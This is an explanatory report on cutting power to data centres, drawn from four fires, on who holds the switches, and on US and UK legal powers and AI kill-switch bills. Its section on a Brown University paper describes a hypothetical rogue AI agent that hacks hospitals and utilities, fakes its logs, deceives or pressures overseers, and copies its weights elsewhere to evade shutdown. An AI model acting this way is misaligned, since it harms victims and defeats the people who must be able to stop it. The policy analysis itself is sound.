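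An inspection also goes out of date as soon as the inspectors leave. They could add their own locks, but a lockout lock is meant to protect workers from mistakes and does little against someone determined to restart the site. OSHA requires only that the lock can't be removed without excessive force or unusual techniques, such as using bolt cutters. Numbered seals would reveal tampering with a breaker, but only when an inspector next checked them. Cameras or sensors on the breakers could raise an alarm sooner if they had a power supply separate from the site's.

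## Fires that forced data centers to be cut off

People rarely shut down an entire working data center. The best records of it come from fires, when the operator, the fire service and sometimes the utility have to isolate the site quickly. Four fires between 2021 and 2026 each led to a deliberate shutdown of the whole site, and the actual times can be compared with those assumed for the invented campus.

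### Strasbourg: the order and the wait

The most detailed account is *Rapport d’enquête sur l’incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022), by BEA-RI, the French bureau that investigates industrial accidents. The site belonged to OVH, a French company that rents out servers, and had four buildings in use. Two 20 kV utility feeds supplied it, each able to take over from the other, and diesel generators and rooms full of lead-acid batteries provided backup power. One guard and two technicians were on duty on the night of March 10, 2021.

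The fire started almost simultaneously in two ground-floor rooms of a building called SBG2, one containing a UPS and the other the batteries connected to it. Investigators had not established the cause when the report came out.

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 00:35 | Fire alarm sounds |
| 00:42 | OVH calls the fire service |
| 00:52 | Fire service alerts the electricity utility |
| 00:58 | Order to cut the site's power |
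| 00:59 | First firefighters arrive and see electric arcs in the power room |
| 01:13 | OVH cuts the backup power to SBG2 |
| 01:27 | Utility crew arrives |
| 01:28 | OVH cuts the backup power to the other three buildings |
| 01:50 | Utility cuts the grid supply at an upstream substation |
| 02:14 | Current still present in SBG2, which is now completely ablaze |
| About 02:30 | Site electrically safe, in BEA-RI's estimate |
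| 03:28 | No current left on the site |

The grid supply stayed on for 52 minutes after the order to cut it. The utility's crew took 29 of those minutes to reach the site. Before they arrived, the utility had refused a request to disconnect SBG2 at the smaller substation that fed it, because that substation belonged to OVH. By the time the crew got there, the fire had made the substation too dangerous to approach. The fire also prevented them from getting permission to cut the supply at the customer's end. An operator then cut the power remotely at the utility's own substation upstream.

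A remote command takes seconds, so nearly all of the 52 minutes were spent on travel, access and deciding where to cut the power. With a prior agreement, the utility might have been able to disconnect the feeds soon after the fire service asked.

OVH's staff had meanwhile disabled the backup supplies. BEA-RI explains that they had to stop the generators from starting when the grid supply went off. They finished 22 minutes before the utility cut the feeds, which was the safer order. If the utility had cut them at 00:58, the generators would probably have started beside the burning building.

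### Why current remained after the cut

With the feeds and generators off, the batteries were the last power source. Nobody on site knew exactly how long they would last. BEA-RI puts their endurance at about 20 minutes after the other supplies stopped, based on an estimate by the utility, and finds this consistent with the fire service's 02:14 entry. By then, 24 minutes had passed and SBG2 still had current.

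A rough calculation shows why the firefighters could not have worked out the time for themselves. SBG2 held 800 batteries of 30 kg each. Lead-acid batteries store something like 30 watt-hours per kilogram, which would give

800 × 30 kg × 30 Wh/kg = 720 kWh.

That could run a 2 MW load for about 22 minutes, or a 0.5 MW load for almost an hour and a half. The actual time depends on how many servers are still drawing power and how many batteries the fire has destroyed.

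The report therefore gives two possible end points for the shutdown. Counting from the order at 00:58, the site took about an hour and a half to become electrically safe and two and a half hours to lose all current. BEA-RI does not explain the hour between them, but lightly loaded batteries in the less damaged buildings may have lasted longer than those in SBG2. BEA-RI mentions no voltage test at either time, so there is no firm evidence that the site was de-energized in the electrician's sense at either point.

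BEA-RI gives several reasons for the delay. The site had no general cut-off that was easy to reach during a fire. Its own substations were too close to the burning building. The generators were set to start whenever the supply failed, even during a fire, and the batteries would keep supplying power for an unknown time. The fire service also had no prepared plan for the site, though OVH's on-call staff helped with the electrical work. Most of these are ordinary features of a reliable data center. BEA-RI remarks that redundant supplies can hinder firefighters if nobody has prepared a simple way to disable them.

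A faster cut might not have saved SBG2. Its open design drew in outside air for cooling and let smoke reach every floor within 15 minutes. It had wooden floors and no automatic extinguishers. Firefighters had been spraying the outside since 01:28, but the flow from the hydrant was too weak, and a pump boat with much more capacity did not arrive until 02:57. BEA-RI treats the slow electrical isolation as one of four factors that helped the fire spread, alongside the building's design, the missing extinguishers and the shortage of water. The fire destroyed SBG2 and four of the twelve rooms in a neighboring building, but hurt nobody.

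### What OVH changed

In its July 2022 reply to the investigators, OVH did not dispute the times of the power cut (OVH, 2022). It described new emergency procedures for cutting the electricity quickly, and rewritten electrical documents that should be easier for firefighters to follow. Local fire services had visited all of the company's sites within four months of the fire.

OVH was also working on remote cut-offs for separate zones. In Strasbourg, the upstream cut disconnected all four buildings from the grid, including those the fire had barely touched. Zoned controls could have spared some customers an outage, but the controls' cables and switches would have had to survive the fire long enough to work.

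The company contests other parts of the report. It says the site had two public hydrants, not one, and that its battery rooms had walls and doors equivalent to those the rules required. It also points out that no regulation required it to install automatic extinguishers. These objections concern the spread of the fire, and none gives a different reason for the slow power cut. The letter does not give a target time for cutting the power or mention any drill of the new procedure, although BEA-RI had recommended exercises.

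### Pangyo: one operator and its tenants

On October 15, 2022, at 15:19, a fire broke out in a battery room on the third basement floor of a colocation data center in Pangyo, south of Seoul. The operator, SK C&C, cut power to the whole site itself. Its tenants included Kakao, which runs South Korea's dominant messaging app.

The gas extinguishers went off but could not put out the lithium-ion battery fire. According to *Kakao, SK C&C expected to clash over compensation for messenger service outage* (Baek, 2022), the fire service asked SK C&C at 16:52 to cut the power so that firefighters could use water. SK C&C then cut the supply to the entire data center.

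The request came 93 minutes after the fire started. The exact time of the cut is uncertain, but it probably came soon after, because Kakao says it received notice at 16:53 and began moving its traffic to another data center at 17:02.

Other published times seem to contradict this. DatacenterDynamics' *South Korea's government to grill Kakao after data center fire* says the power went off immediately. Lim's *Ministry of Science and ICT "Prompt Support for Recovery from Fire Incident* reports a ministry statement from the same day that the power went out at about 15:22, three minutes into the fire.

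The Pangyo data center probably lost power twice, first by accident and then on purpose. According to Oh's *Cause of the Pangyo Data Center Fire Ultimately Attributed to the Battery*, the government's investigation found that heat stopped some of the UPS units, which were not fully walled off from the batteries. The servers they powered went off. Later the operator cut the entire supply to prevent current from leaking through water. *ICT Ministry completes its probe of Kakao service outage* adds that the backup supply also went off.

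The deliberate power cut stopped only some of Kakao's approximately 32,000 servers in the building. Kakao's services began to fail at around 15:30, more than an hour before the fire service requested the cut. The cut turned off whatever was still running and kept everything off while the firefighters worked. It is unknown how many servers had already stopped and how many the cut turned off.

### The dispute over notice

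SK C&C and Kakao, its tenant, disagree about whether Kakao had any say in cutting the power. Lee's *SK C&C "Reported Fire to Kakao Within 4 Minutes"...Tense Standoff* describes call records that SK C&C released six days after the fire. SK C&C says it told Kakao at 16:40 that the firefighters would have to use water and that the power would have to go off, and that the two companies discussed this. It says it then called two Kakao affiliates at 16:42 and 16:43. Kakao says the notice arrived at 16:53.

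The 13-minute difference is long enough for a tenant whose servers were still on to save open files and shut down many machines. In SK C&C's version, its call also came 12 minutes before the fire service's request, which is possible if, as SK C&C says, firefighters had already told it that they could not avoid using water.

The companies also disagree about the call, which SK C&C describes as a consultation and Kakao as a notification. Kang's *"Announced First" VS "Found Out by Phone Call"* quotes Kakao's reply that most of its servers were already unusable by then, so the question no longer mattered much. This is convincing with regard to the outage, because a Kakao affiliate was already asking about failed servers at 15:35, but it doesn't settle whether an operator should wait for a tenant's agreement in a fire. Neither company reports that the discussion delayed the power cut.

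Restoring the power took far longer than cutting it. By the next day Kakao had brought back 12,000 of its servers, according to The Korea Times' *Kakao on track to fully restore services after fire* (2022). The building's full supply returned at about 05:00 on October 19, three and a half days after the fire service's request. Choi and Cha's *Announcement of Digital Service Disruption Investigation Results by Relevant Ministries* reports that Kakao's services fully recovered at 23:00 on October 20, 42 hours later. Naver, an internet company with servers in the same building, had better duplication between data centers and restored most of its main functions within 12 hours.

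The government told SK C&C to make it possible to cut power to only the affected area, without entering it. OVH had described similar plans more than four months earlier. SK C&C had a manual for responding to fires, but investigators found no detailed plan or drills for a fire like this one.

### Daejeon: a fire that began with a disconnection

South Korea's government ran a large share of its computer systems in a data center in Daejeon, operated by the National Information Resources Service. After the Pangyo fire, the Service recognized the danger of keeping lithium batteries in its server rooms and decided to move them to the basement. On September 26, 2025, one caught fire while workers were moving them.

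A year after the fire, state auditors found that workers had dismantled the battery racks without fully cutting the power to them and had not properly insulated the cable ends, according to Financial News' *BAI* (2026). The auditors presume that sparks between two racks started the fire. The day after the fire began, Vice Minister Kim Minjae had instead said that the battery had already been disconnected, according to The Asia Business Daily.

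Both statements could be partly right. Workers can disconnect a set of batteries from the UPS and still leave the racks connected to each other, and charged batteries keep their voltage even when disconnected. But the auditors' account deserves more weight because they had a year to investigate, whereas Kim was speaking within a day.

The police also concluded that workers had failed to cut the power properly. In December 2025, they referred nine people, including the Service's former head, to prosecutors on suspicion of causing the fire through negligence (이, 2026, *공소청 '국가 전산망 마비' 국정자원 화재 사건 보완수사 요구*). Prosecutors asked for further investigation in October 2026, so the criminal case was still unresolved more than a year after the fire.

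The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) describes how the firms that had won the contract passed the work down a chain of subcontracts to two unlicensed companies. Those companies worked without help from the battery's manufacturer, and the Service had not required a work plan for its supervisors to review. Isolating a battery is routine for trained electricians with a written procedure, but this crew appears to have had neither the training nor the procedure.

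### Why 647 systems went off

The fire started at about 20:15 in server room 7-1 on the fifth floor, and power to that room went off about two hours and 47 minutes later, at 23:02. The Service shut down the rest of the center's systems between 02:50 and 06:20 the next morning to protect them from overheating. These times come from *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a plan by South Korea's national AI strategy committee (국가인공지능전략위원회).

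Kim said that the fire had disrupted the air conditioning and that officials feared the servers would heat up rapidly. They shut the systems down as a precaution. Most of the affected servers were outside the burning room and had power until the shutdown, but they could not run safely without cooling.

Officials initially counted 647 affected systems. The Korea Times (2025) breaks these down into 436 public services and 211 internal government networks. The committee later counted 709, every system in the center. The shutdown lasted three and a half hours, so staff turned off at most about 200 systems an hour. The true rate was lower because the fire had already stopped some of the 709.

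That is much slower than the ten minutes assumed for the prepared crew on the hypothetical campus. An AI campus has thousands of nearly identical servers that one script can turn off, while a government data center has hundreds of different systems, many of which exchange data, and staff may have to stop them in a particular order. The government's long shutdown is probably a poor guide to shutdown times for a training cluster, but a better guide to those for an ordinary colocation building with many tenants.

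The auditors blame the Service for part of the delay in the burning room. Its manual called for cutting the room's power and putting waterproof sheets over the equipment before firefighters arrived. Staff in Daejeon did neither, and asked the firefighters not to use water, to protect the computers. The fire burned for nearly 22 hours and destroyed 384 batteries and the whole of room 7-1. At Pangyo, by contrast, the operator cut the power so that the fire service could use water.

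Firefighters also knew little about the building. Five months earlier, the Service had refused a fire safety inspection, saying its server rooms were a security zone. The acting head of the fire agency later told parliament that crews had trouble getting the building's plans during the fire, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Acting Fire Agency Chief* (2025). Such secrecy can leave a fire crew without the information it needs to turn off the power.

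Staff repaired the cooling for the second, third and fourth floors at 05:30 on September 28 and began restarting systems at 20:00 that day. By then, the last systems to be shut down had been off for nearly 38 hours. Full recovery took 95 days. Telecompaper's *Korea tightens data centre safety requirements following battery fire* (2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, a government committee approved mandatory safety procedures for installing, replacing and moving major data center equipment.

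### United Arab Emirates: grid and generators together

In March 2026, objects struck an Amazon Web Services (AWS) data center in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. AWS reported that the fire department shut off the facility's power and its generators while fighting the fire.

With both sources off, the UPS batteries were probably the only large source left. Batteries of a typical size would have run the servers at full load for a few more minutes, but AWS did not say what they did. The public account also does not show whether firefighters operated the switches themselves or directed AWS staff to do it.

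AWS then had to wait for permission to turn the power back on. Operators normally decide for themselves when to close a breaker, and the published accounts of the restarts at Pangyo and Daejeon describe repairs and recovery work. A fire service may keep a site off because the building is unstable, wet equipment could short-circuit, or the fire could start again. The legal basis for such an order varies by country. The wait also protects the crew, much as a lock on a breaker does, provided that nobody on site can ignore the order.

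### The four shutdowns compared

The Strasbourg times in this table run from the order to cut the power, but the Pangyo and Daejeon times run from the start of the fire, so they cannot be used to rank the sites by speed.

| | Strasbourg, 2021 | Pangyo, 2022 | Daejeon, 2025 | UAE, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who wanted the power off | Fire service | Fire service | The center's own officials, because cooling had failed | Fire service |
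| Who acted | OVH disabled the backup; the utility cut the feeds | SK C&C | The center's staff | Fire service, by AWS's account |
| How long it took | 52 minutes from the order to the grid cut; 1.5 to 2.5 hours until the site was safe or had no current | Request 93 minutes after the fire began; cut probably within minutes | 2 hours 47 minutes until the burning room lost power; about 10 hours until all systems were off | Not published |
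| What stayed live | Batteries, for at least 24 minutes after the grid cut | Charge in the burning batteries; other equipment unknown | Supply to the other rooms, at least until their systems were off | Probably the UPS batteries for some minutes |
| What the restart waited for | Safety checks | Repairs; full supply after 3.5 days | Cooling; first restarts after nearly 38 hours | Permission |

Daejeon differs from the other three cases in that most of its systems were turned off by shutting down the servers, which did not require cutting their power. It therefore reached a weaker kind of "off" than Strasbourg did. No published account describes a crew locking every breaker and testing every circuit, so all four sites may have fallen short of the strongest condition, which is to be de-energized and locked out.

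### How far four fires can guide a planned shutdown

The published cases are few and probably lean toward slow or troubled shutdowns, because a fire that staff put out after cutting the power to one room in two minutes would attract little attention and no official inquiry. Uptime Institute's *Major data center fire highlights criticality of IT services*, written after the Pangyo fire, counts 14 high-profile outages since 2020 caused by fires or fire suppression systems, and calls data center fires infrequent.

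Fire also blocked the way to the substations at Strasbourg, stopped some of the UPS units at Pangyo and disrupted the cooling in Daejeon. In a planned shutdown, a crew could walk to every switch, keep the pumps on, wait for the servers to save their work, and disconnect the batteries instead of waiting for them to run down. A planned shutdown of a similar site should therefore be faster and more complete than any of the four.

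The people involved in these fires, however, broadly agreed that the power had to go off, even if they disagreed about water or notice. OVH's staff disabled their own generators, and SK C&C cut off its own customers. If OVH had refused to help, the utility could still have cut the feeds to the Strasbourg site, but the generators would have started, and an outside crew would have had to find and stop them without help from staff who knew the site.

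The sites also differ in size. The drawings in BEA-RI's report label the Strasbourg substations at 20 MW, a fifth of the invented campus's load. None of the four accounts describes a large AI training site, gas turbines as the everyday supply, or batteries in hundreds of racks. Multiplying the Strasbourg times by five would not work, because ten crews can work on ten buildings at once, but a single missing drawing can delay all of them.

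Other data centers are more likely to share the causes of delay in these fires than the exact shutdown times. At Strasbourg, the utility opened the feeds remotely once the parties had agreed where to cut, and the long waits came from problems with access, ownership and batteries that nobody had planned for. In Daejeon, staff did not follow the instruction in their manual to cut the room's power. An owner could check for most of these problems before a shutdown by agreeing with the utility on where to cut, giving the fire service up-to-date drawings, and timing a drill on one building.

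## Who holds the switches and who can order them used

Nobody refused to cut the power in the four fires, but if the people who control a site's power do refuse, someone needs the legal right to overrule them. That right usually belongs to people who don't operate the equipment, such as a judge who can order a shutdown. A night technician can turn off a server hall in seconds but has no authority to decide that a tenant's business should stop.

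### What each party can disconnect

The times in this table start when the party decides to act, and deciding may take far longer.

| Party | What it can cut | Usual basis | How soon | What may keep running |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI developer | Its own jobs, servers and customer accounts | Ownership; terms of service | Seconds to minutes | Copies on other companies' servers |
| Cloud provider | A customer's rented machines and network access | Terms of service | Minutes | The customer's copies elsewhere |
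| Colocation landlord | Breakers that feed a tenant's racks, or the whole building | Lease | Minutes, if staff are on site | Batteries in the tenant's racks |
| Facility crew | Every breaker, engine and battery on the site | Employer's instructions | Seconds for one room; about two hours to isolate a prepared campus | Charge in the batteries |
| Utility | The utility feeds | Service rules; grid emergency rules | Seconds | Everything on batteries or generators |
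| Gas supplier | The gas line | Supply contract; pipeline safety rules | Minutes | Diesel engines, batteries, any utility feeds |
| Fire service | Whatever endangers people at the scene | Fire code | From arrival, with help from staff | Batteries, for a while |

The developer can stop its own jobs without anyone's permission. If it licenses a model's weights to another company that runs them on its own servers, the developer can't stop those copies itself. It can cancel the license, but that doesn't shut down the servers. Axios points out that even within one company, a strong AI system runs across many computers, so there is no single machine to unplug.

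A cloud provider owns the servers it rents out and runs the software that divides each one among customers, so it can stop a customer's machine without the customer's password. Amazon's standard agreement, for example, lets the company suspend an account as soon as it gives notice if the account is a security risk to others. Knowing which account to suspend is harder, because providers don't normally look at what their customers run, and an AI agent could be using several accounts under different names. The largest AI companies negotiate their own contracts, which are mostly secret and may make suspension harder.

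A colocation landlord can typically cut power to a tenant who endangers the building or ignores a written warning about unpaid rent. It is less clear whether the landlord can do so because a tenant is harming strangers over the internet, though many leases ban illegal activity. A landlord that cuts power wrongly may owe the tenant damages, so it will probably want an official order, or at least a written request, before it opens a breaker.

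The facility crew has physical access to the most switches but the least authority to use them. Its members can normally cut the power on their own judgment to save someone from a shock or a fire, but they need a manager's approval for anything else. Federal prosecutors charged the contractor who pressed the emergency button at California's grid operator in 2007, so a technician has good reason to refuse a caller who claims to be from the government.

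Utilities can cut power to a whole site faster than anyone else, but they have a legal duty to serve their customers. Their service rules usually allow disconnection without notice for dangerous wiring, tampering, or equipment that disturbs other customers' supply. None of these grounds covers a data center whose computers are attacking a hospital in another state.

A gas supplier matters only at sites with their own turbines or engines. After someone closes the valve, the gas left in the pipe keeps the turbines going for a short time. Suppose the invented campus had a 100 MW gas plant at the end of one kilometer of pipe, 30 cm wide. The pipe holds about 71 cubic meters. If the turbines can run while the pressure falls from 40 to 20 times atmospheric, and turn 35 percent of the gas's heat into electricity, the pipe contains

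71 m³ × 20 × 10 kWh/m³ × 0.35 ≈ 5 MWh,

or three minutes of supply. Pipeline companies can interrupt customers on cheaper contracts when gas is short, but customers with firm contracts are entitled to their gas. Federal regulators can order a dangerous pipeline shut, which again concerns the pipe and not what the customer does with the electricity.

Officials have more power before a gas line is built. According to Axios, New Mexico's top land official rejected a pipeline in July 2026 that was meant to supply the fuel cells at Project Jupiter, and the rejection could contribute to a delay of years.

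### The Brown University paper

The most detailed study of public authority is *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the Climate Solutions Lab at Brown University, published on October 28, 2026. The paper considers what would happen if the US government concluded that an AI system had escaped its company's control and had to be stopped by cutting its power. It calls cutting grid power "at best a weak backstop" and finds that neither federal nor state officials could do it quickly within the law. If the companies did not act voluntarily, the realistic route would be through the courts.

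The paper covers US sites that run models, but not those where companies train them. Running a model takes far less computing than training it, so many more sites could do it, and they are smaller and harder to spot.

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses in six steps, with cutting power last because it is the least precise and costs the most.

| Rung | Response | Who acts | Why it may fail |
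| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Detect the problem | Developer, or the company using the model | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect it from the network and revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on hardware the developer doesn't control |
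| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, colocation operator | Many companies must act, one missed path is enough, and the law is untested or unsuitable |
| 6 | Disconnect the grid supply | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers abroad |

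The last option matters only if the others fail. The developer might refuse or be unable to act, or its own monitoring might have been turned against it. The people responsible might also fail to agree in time that they have lost control. Colgan and colleagues argue that these failures are not independent, because a capable AI could cause all of them by deceiving or pressuring the people who would otherwise stop it. Redundant power paths had the same problem, with one shared cause responsible for most of the damage.

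In the main example, which is deliberately modest, a mid-sized company licenses a model, retrains it for commercial hacking work, and runs it on rented capacity in a colocation data center. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospitals, and starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. It gives the company false logs. The model's developer cannot stop the agent because the license gives the developer no control over the retrained agent or its hardware. Nobody can revoke all the agent's credentials because no complete list of them exists.

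The example is deliberately this size because in a far greater emergency, officials might simply ignore the legal obstacles. There is some precedent for this. In April 1952, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful, but only after nearly eight weeks.

The paper identifies five ways in which a power cut could fail today. These include the difficulty of finding the building where the agent is running, backup power supplies, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. The backup power problem is the best supported, because backup supplies kept dozens of data centers running when they lost grid power in two recent events in Virginia. Colgan and colleagues also concede that if an agent can set itself up elsewhere faster than officials can detect it and issue an order, cutting the power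 is unlikely to work at all.

The last rung of the ladder, opening the utility feeds, is the most disruptive, but at a conventional data center it isn't the most effective. Suppose the hacking company rented 28 of the invented campus's 570 racks. The landlord could open 56 breakers, an A and a B for each rack, and the agent would stop within minutes unless the racks had batteries. If the utility opened both feeds instead, the other 542 racks would be forced onto diesel too, and the agent would keep running for up to two days.

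### Powers that already exist

Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) summarizes the paper's legal argument that the people who wrote the grid's rules did not anticipate an urgent need to disconnect an industrial site, or a building whose computers could harm people thousands of miles away. Several existing powers nearly cover such a case, but each has a gap because it was written for another purpose.

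Fire and building codes have the fastest procedures. The fire officer in charge at an emergency can take whatever action is reasonably necessary to control it. Under the International Building Code, which most US states and cities have adopted in some form, the local building official can also authorize disconnecting a building's utilities to remove an immediate hazard to life or property. Because the code regulates buildings and their equipment, a court would probably expect the hazard to come from the wiring, the gas pipes or the structure, even though the wording alone could cover a dangerous AI. A fire chief would therefore have a weak legal basis for cutting the power because of what the software was doing.

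These powers also don't remove practical problems like the ones that kept the grid supply on for 52 minutes at Strasbourg.

A federal judge can quickly issue a temporary restraining order, without hearing from the other side, if waiting would cause irreparable harm. The order lasts up to 14 days unless the judge extends it. The applicant still needs a legal claim, evidence, and a named person or company for the order to bind. It is difficult to identify whom to name if nobody knows where the agent is running.

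A court can order the seizure of machines inside other companies' data centers, as one did in the 2011 case against Rustock, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. Microsoft sued the network's unknown operators in February and obtained a secret order. In mid-March, US marshals and Microsoft staff went to hosting companies in seven cities and seized the control servers. But the case took about five weeks, and the seizure worked partly because the operators didn't know it was coming.

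A company can delay a court order by contesting it. In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software to help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, under an old law that lets federal courts require help from third parties. Apple objected, and about six weeks later the FBI withdrew its request because it had found another way to unlock the phone. A data center landlord could raise similar objections, though opening a breaker is a much smaller demand than writing software.

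An AI agent might need much less time than this. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second, copying the 2 terabytes of weights in a trillion-parameter model takes

2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 ÷ 10¹⁰ bits/s = 1,600 s,

or about 27 minutes. The agent would also need access to its own weights and enough suitable hardware at the other end, which is probably the harder part. Still, even an order obtained the same afternoon could come too late.

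Federal emergency electricity orders rest on section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the Energy Secretary order temporary connections and the generation or delivery of electricity during a war or an emergency, such as a sudden shortage. Congress wrote it to keep power flowing. The list of emergencies ends with "other causes," so a secretary could try to apply it more broadly, but the law doesn't mention turning a customer off.

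Luke and Harrison (2026) write that before Energy Secretary Chris Wright issued an order early that year, it was unclear whether data centers would draw less power from the grid in an emergency. The later orders that Spotlight PA describes relieve the grid by moving data centers onto their own generators, so the computers stay on.

A newer section of the same act fits better. If the president declares a grid security emergency in writing, the Energy Secretary can order measures to protect the grid without notice or a hearing. Such an emergency can be caused by a malicious act using electronic communications. An AI attack on power stations might qualify if a court accepted that software can act maliciously. The section would not cover an attack only on hospitals, because the orders must protect or restore the grid.

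Texas has gone furthest in letting utilities disconnect data centers. Its 2025 law, Senate Bill 6, applies to sites of 75 MW or more, so it would cover the invented campus. Sites that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut them off when the grid operator has to shed load to prevent a wider collapse. When power is short, the grid operator can also tell large sites with enough backup power to switch to it or reduce their demand. These powers apply only during an electricity shortage, so officials could not lawfully use them against a dangerous AI at other times. But the law puts the switches and procedures in place, and the legislature could add another reason to use them.

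pv magazine, apparently describing the same law, reports that people in the industry call it a "kill switch". It quotes James Roth of Bloom Energy, who says the risk of sudden shutoffs is "simply unsustainable" for operators that have promised their customers uptime. Bloom sells fuel cells for on-site power, so it benefits if data centers worry about this. But Roth is probably right about how they will respond. The more often utilities disconnect data centers to save the grid, the more their owners will spend on generation of their own, and the less a utility's switch will be worth in any other kind of emergency.

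PJM is moving in the same direction. According to a blog by the design company ZURB, a weak source for the details, PJM will cut off data centers of 50 MW or more during shortages from June 2027. The data centers will be paid and will usually get between 30 minutes and a few days of warning. Advance warning makes sense when the goal is to relieve a shortage, but it would be a serious flaw if the goal were to stop an AI that could read the notice.

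An old law also supports forced network disconnection, the fifth rung. The Communications Act lets the president close or take over wire communications facilities after proclaiming a war or the threat of one. It would be hard to justify calling a rogue program at a mid-sized company a threat of war.

General emergency powers are the most promising exception to the paper's claim. In California, for instance, the governor can declare a state of emergency over extreme danger to people or property, and the statute lists cyberterrorism among the possible causes. The governor can then commandeer private property if the state pays its reasonable value. As written, the law seems to allow officials to take over a data center and turn it off the same day. Nobody appears to have used the power this way, and the data center's lawyers would argue that the legislature never intended it. The power would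 also apply only to sites in California.

Britain has a comparable law for the whole country, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It lets ministers make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security. These regulations can authorize confiscating or destroying property, but they lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them. The government did not use the act even during the COVID-19 pandemic, which suggests that ministers would hesitate to use it on a data center.

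Colgan and colleagues' conclusion is therefore well supported for electricity law. It is less certain for general emergency powers, mainly because no court has ruled on a case like this. The conclusion matters most when the landlord refuses to help, because a willing landlord doesn't need an order.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Members of Congress have proposed filling the gap with laws that require a way to shut down AI systems. The best documented proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, which Reps. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced. Lieu's office announced the bill on July 23, 2026 (*REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*).

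The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), in the sponsor's text of July 13, would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. It would apply to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users and shut the system down. They would also have to report incidents within 15 days.

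The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after certain incidents, but would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. These incidents include an AI sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction, unintended behavior that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage, and a "loss-of-control scenario", which the text defines as an AI pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend. That definition is so broad that an ordinary software bug might fit it.

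The company would have to comply as soon as practicable. It could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime, and a federal appeals court could review it later. In court, the government usually has to persuade a judge before anything happens, so issuing the order first would probably save days or weeks.

A company that disobeys an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. The smallest company covered earns $500 million a year from the system, or about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine is nearly 15 times its daily revenue. For a company that earns $50 billion a year, it is about 15 percent of daily revenue. A large company convinced the government was wrong could afford to pay the fine for a while. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order, but that would bring back some of the delay.

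The text has no provision on electricity. It lists software actions, but the list is not exhaustive, so the secretary could arguably order a company to turn off servers it controls. The order binds only the AI company, not a colocation landlord, utility or gas supplier, and it doesn't mention batteries or generators. It also requires the company to preserve the model's weights and activity records. An abrupt power cut could destroy recent records still in memory, so the company would have another reason to prefer a halt command.

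The act would also not cover the Brown paper's example, because the hacking company is too small and the developer has no control over the retrained agent. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu acknowledges that the act would not affect open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Lieu calls these "a difficult problem" because a company cannot fix a model after releasing it onto the internet. Even a new model from a large company might not be covered at first, because the revenue test, read literally, counts earnings from that system in the previous year, when it may not have existed. The Department of Homeland Security could correct this when it updates the definitions, which it would have to do within 90 days.

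Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (November 26, 2026) reported that Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to pass the shutdown powers before the new Congress meets in early January 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then expires, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

### The other proposals

In September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to advance a similar idea, the AI Emergency Button Act, by unanimous consent (*US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, The Express Tribune, 2026). The attempt failed, but one objection is enough to block such a request, so the failure doesn't show how many senators opposed the bill. Everett and Gold (2026) had reported the day before, in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that the chance to act before the midterm elections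 was essentially gone, although a few senators were still trying.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also points to Senate bill 5417, which may be Kennedy's, and to a bill by Representative Tom Kean of New Jersey. It describes the proposals, as a group, as requiring switches that can quickly interrupt an AI system or restrict what it does. Some would also let officials order the switches used.

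On September 18, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order with the announced aims of speeding up independent oversight and advancing the creation of an AI kill switch. A governor's order directs state agencies and generally cannot impose new duties on private companies without a statute behind it. The order is therefore better understood as a first step toward designing a kill switch than as authority to use one.

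Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision. The AI Kill Switch Act is a clear example. Nothing in the published descriptions of the other proposals suggests any authority over on-site generators or batteries either. A law covering that equipment would have to bind the owner of the building as well as the owner of the model. It might require each large site to keep an up-to-date list of its power sources, name someone who can isolate them at any hour, and practice the shutdown. Lawmakers could set these requirements before deciding which official should give the order.

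### Matching the switch to the incident

Feldgoise and colleagues argue that no single switch suits every incident. Refineries and chemical plants have had automatic emergency shutdowns for decades, but those stop a known process in a known place. AI incidents vary much more. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, blocking the account or its internet address may be enough. If an agent has escaped without its operator noticing, several broader measures may be necessary, and those who control them would have to coordinate.

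Switches could exist at several levels, from the chips and the building to the network and the software. Each level has its own owner, who may not be the developer. Switches at each level can be narrow or broad, so an owner could disconnect one chip or a whole data center. Broader actions do more collateral damage. Whoever gives the order therefore has to know where the incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to contact them, and how to check that it worked.

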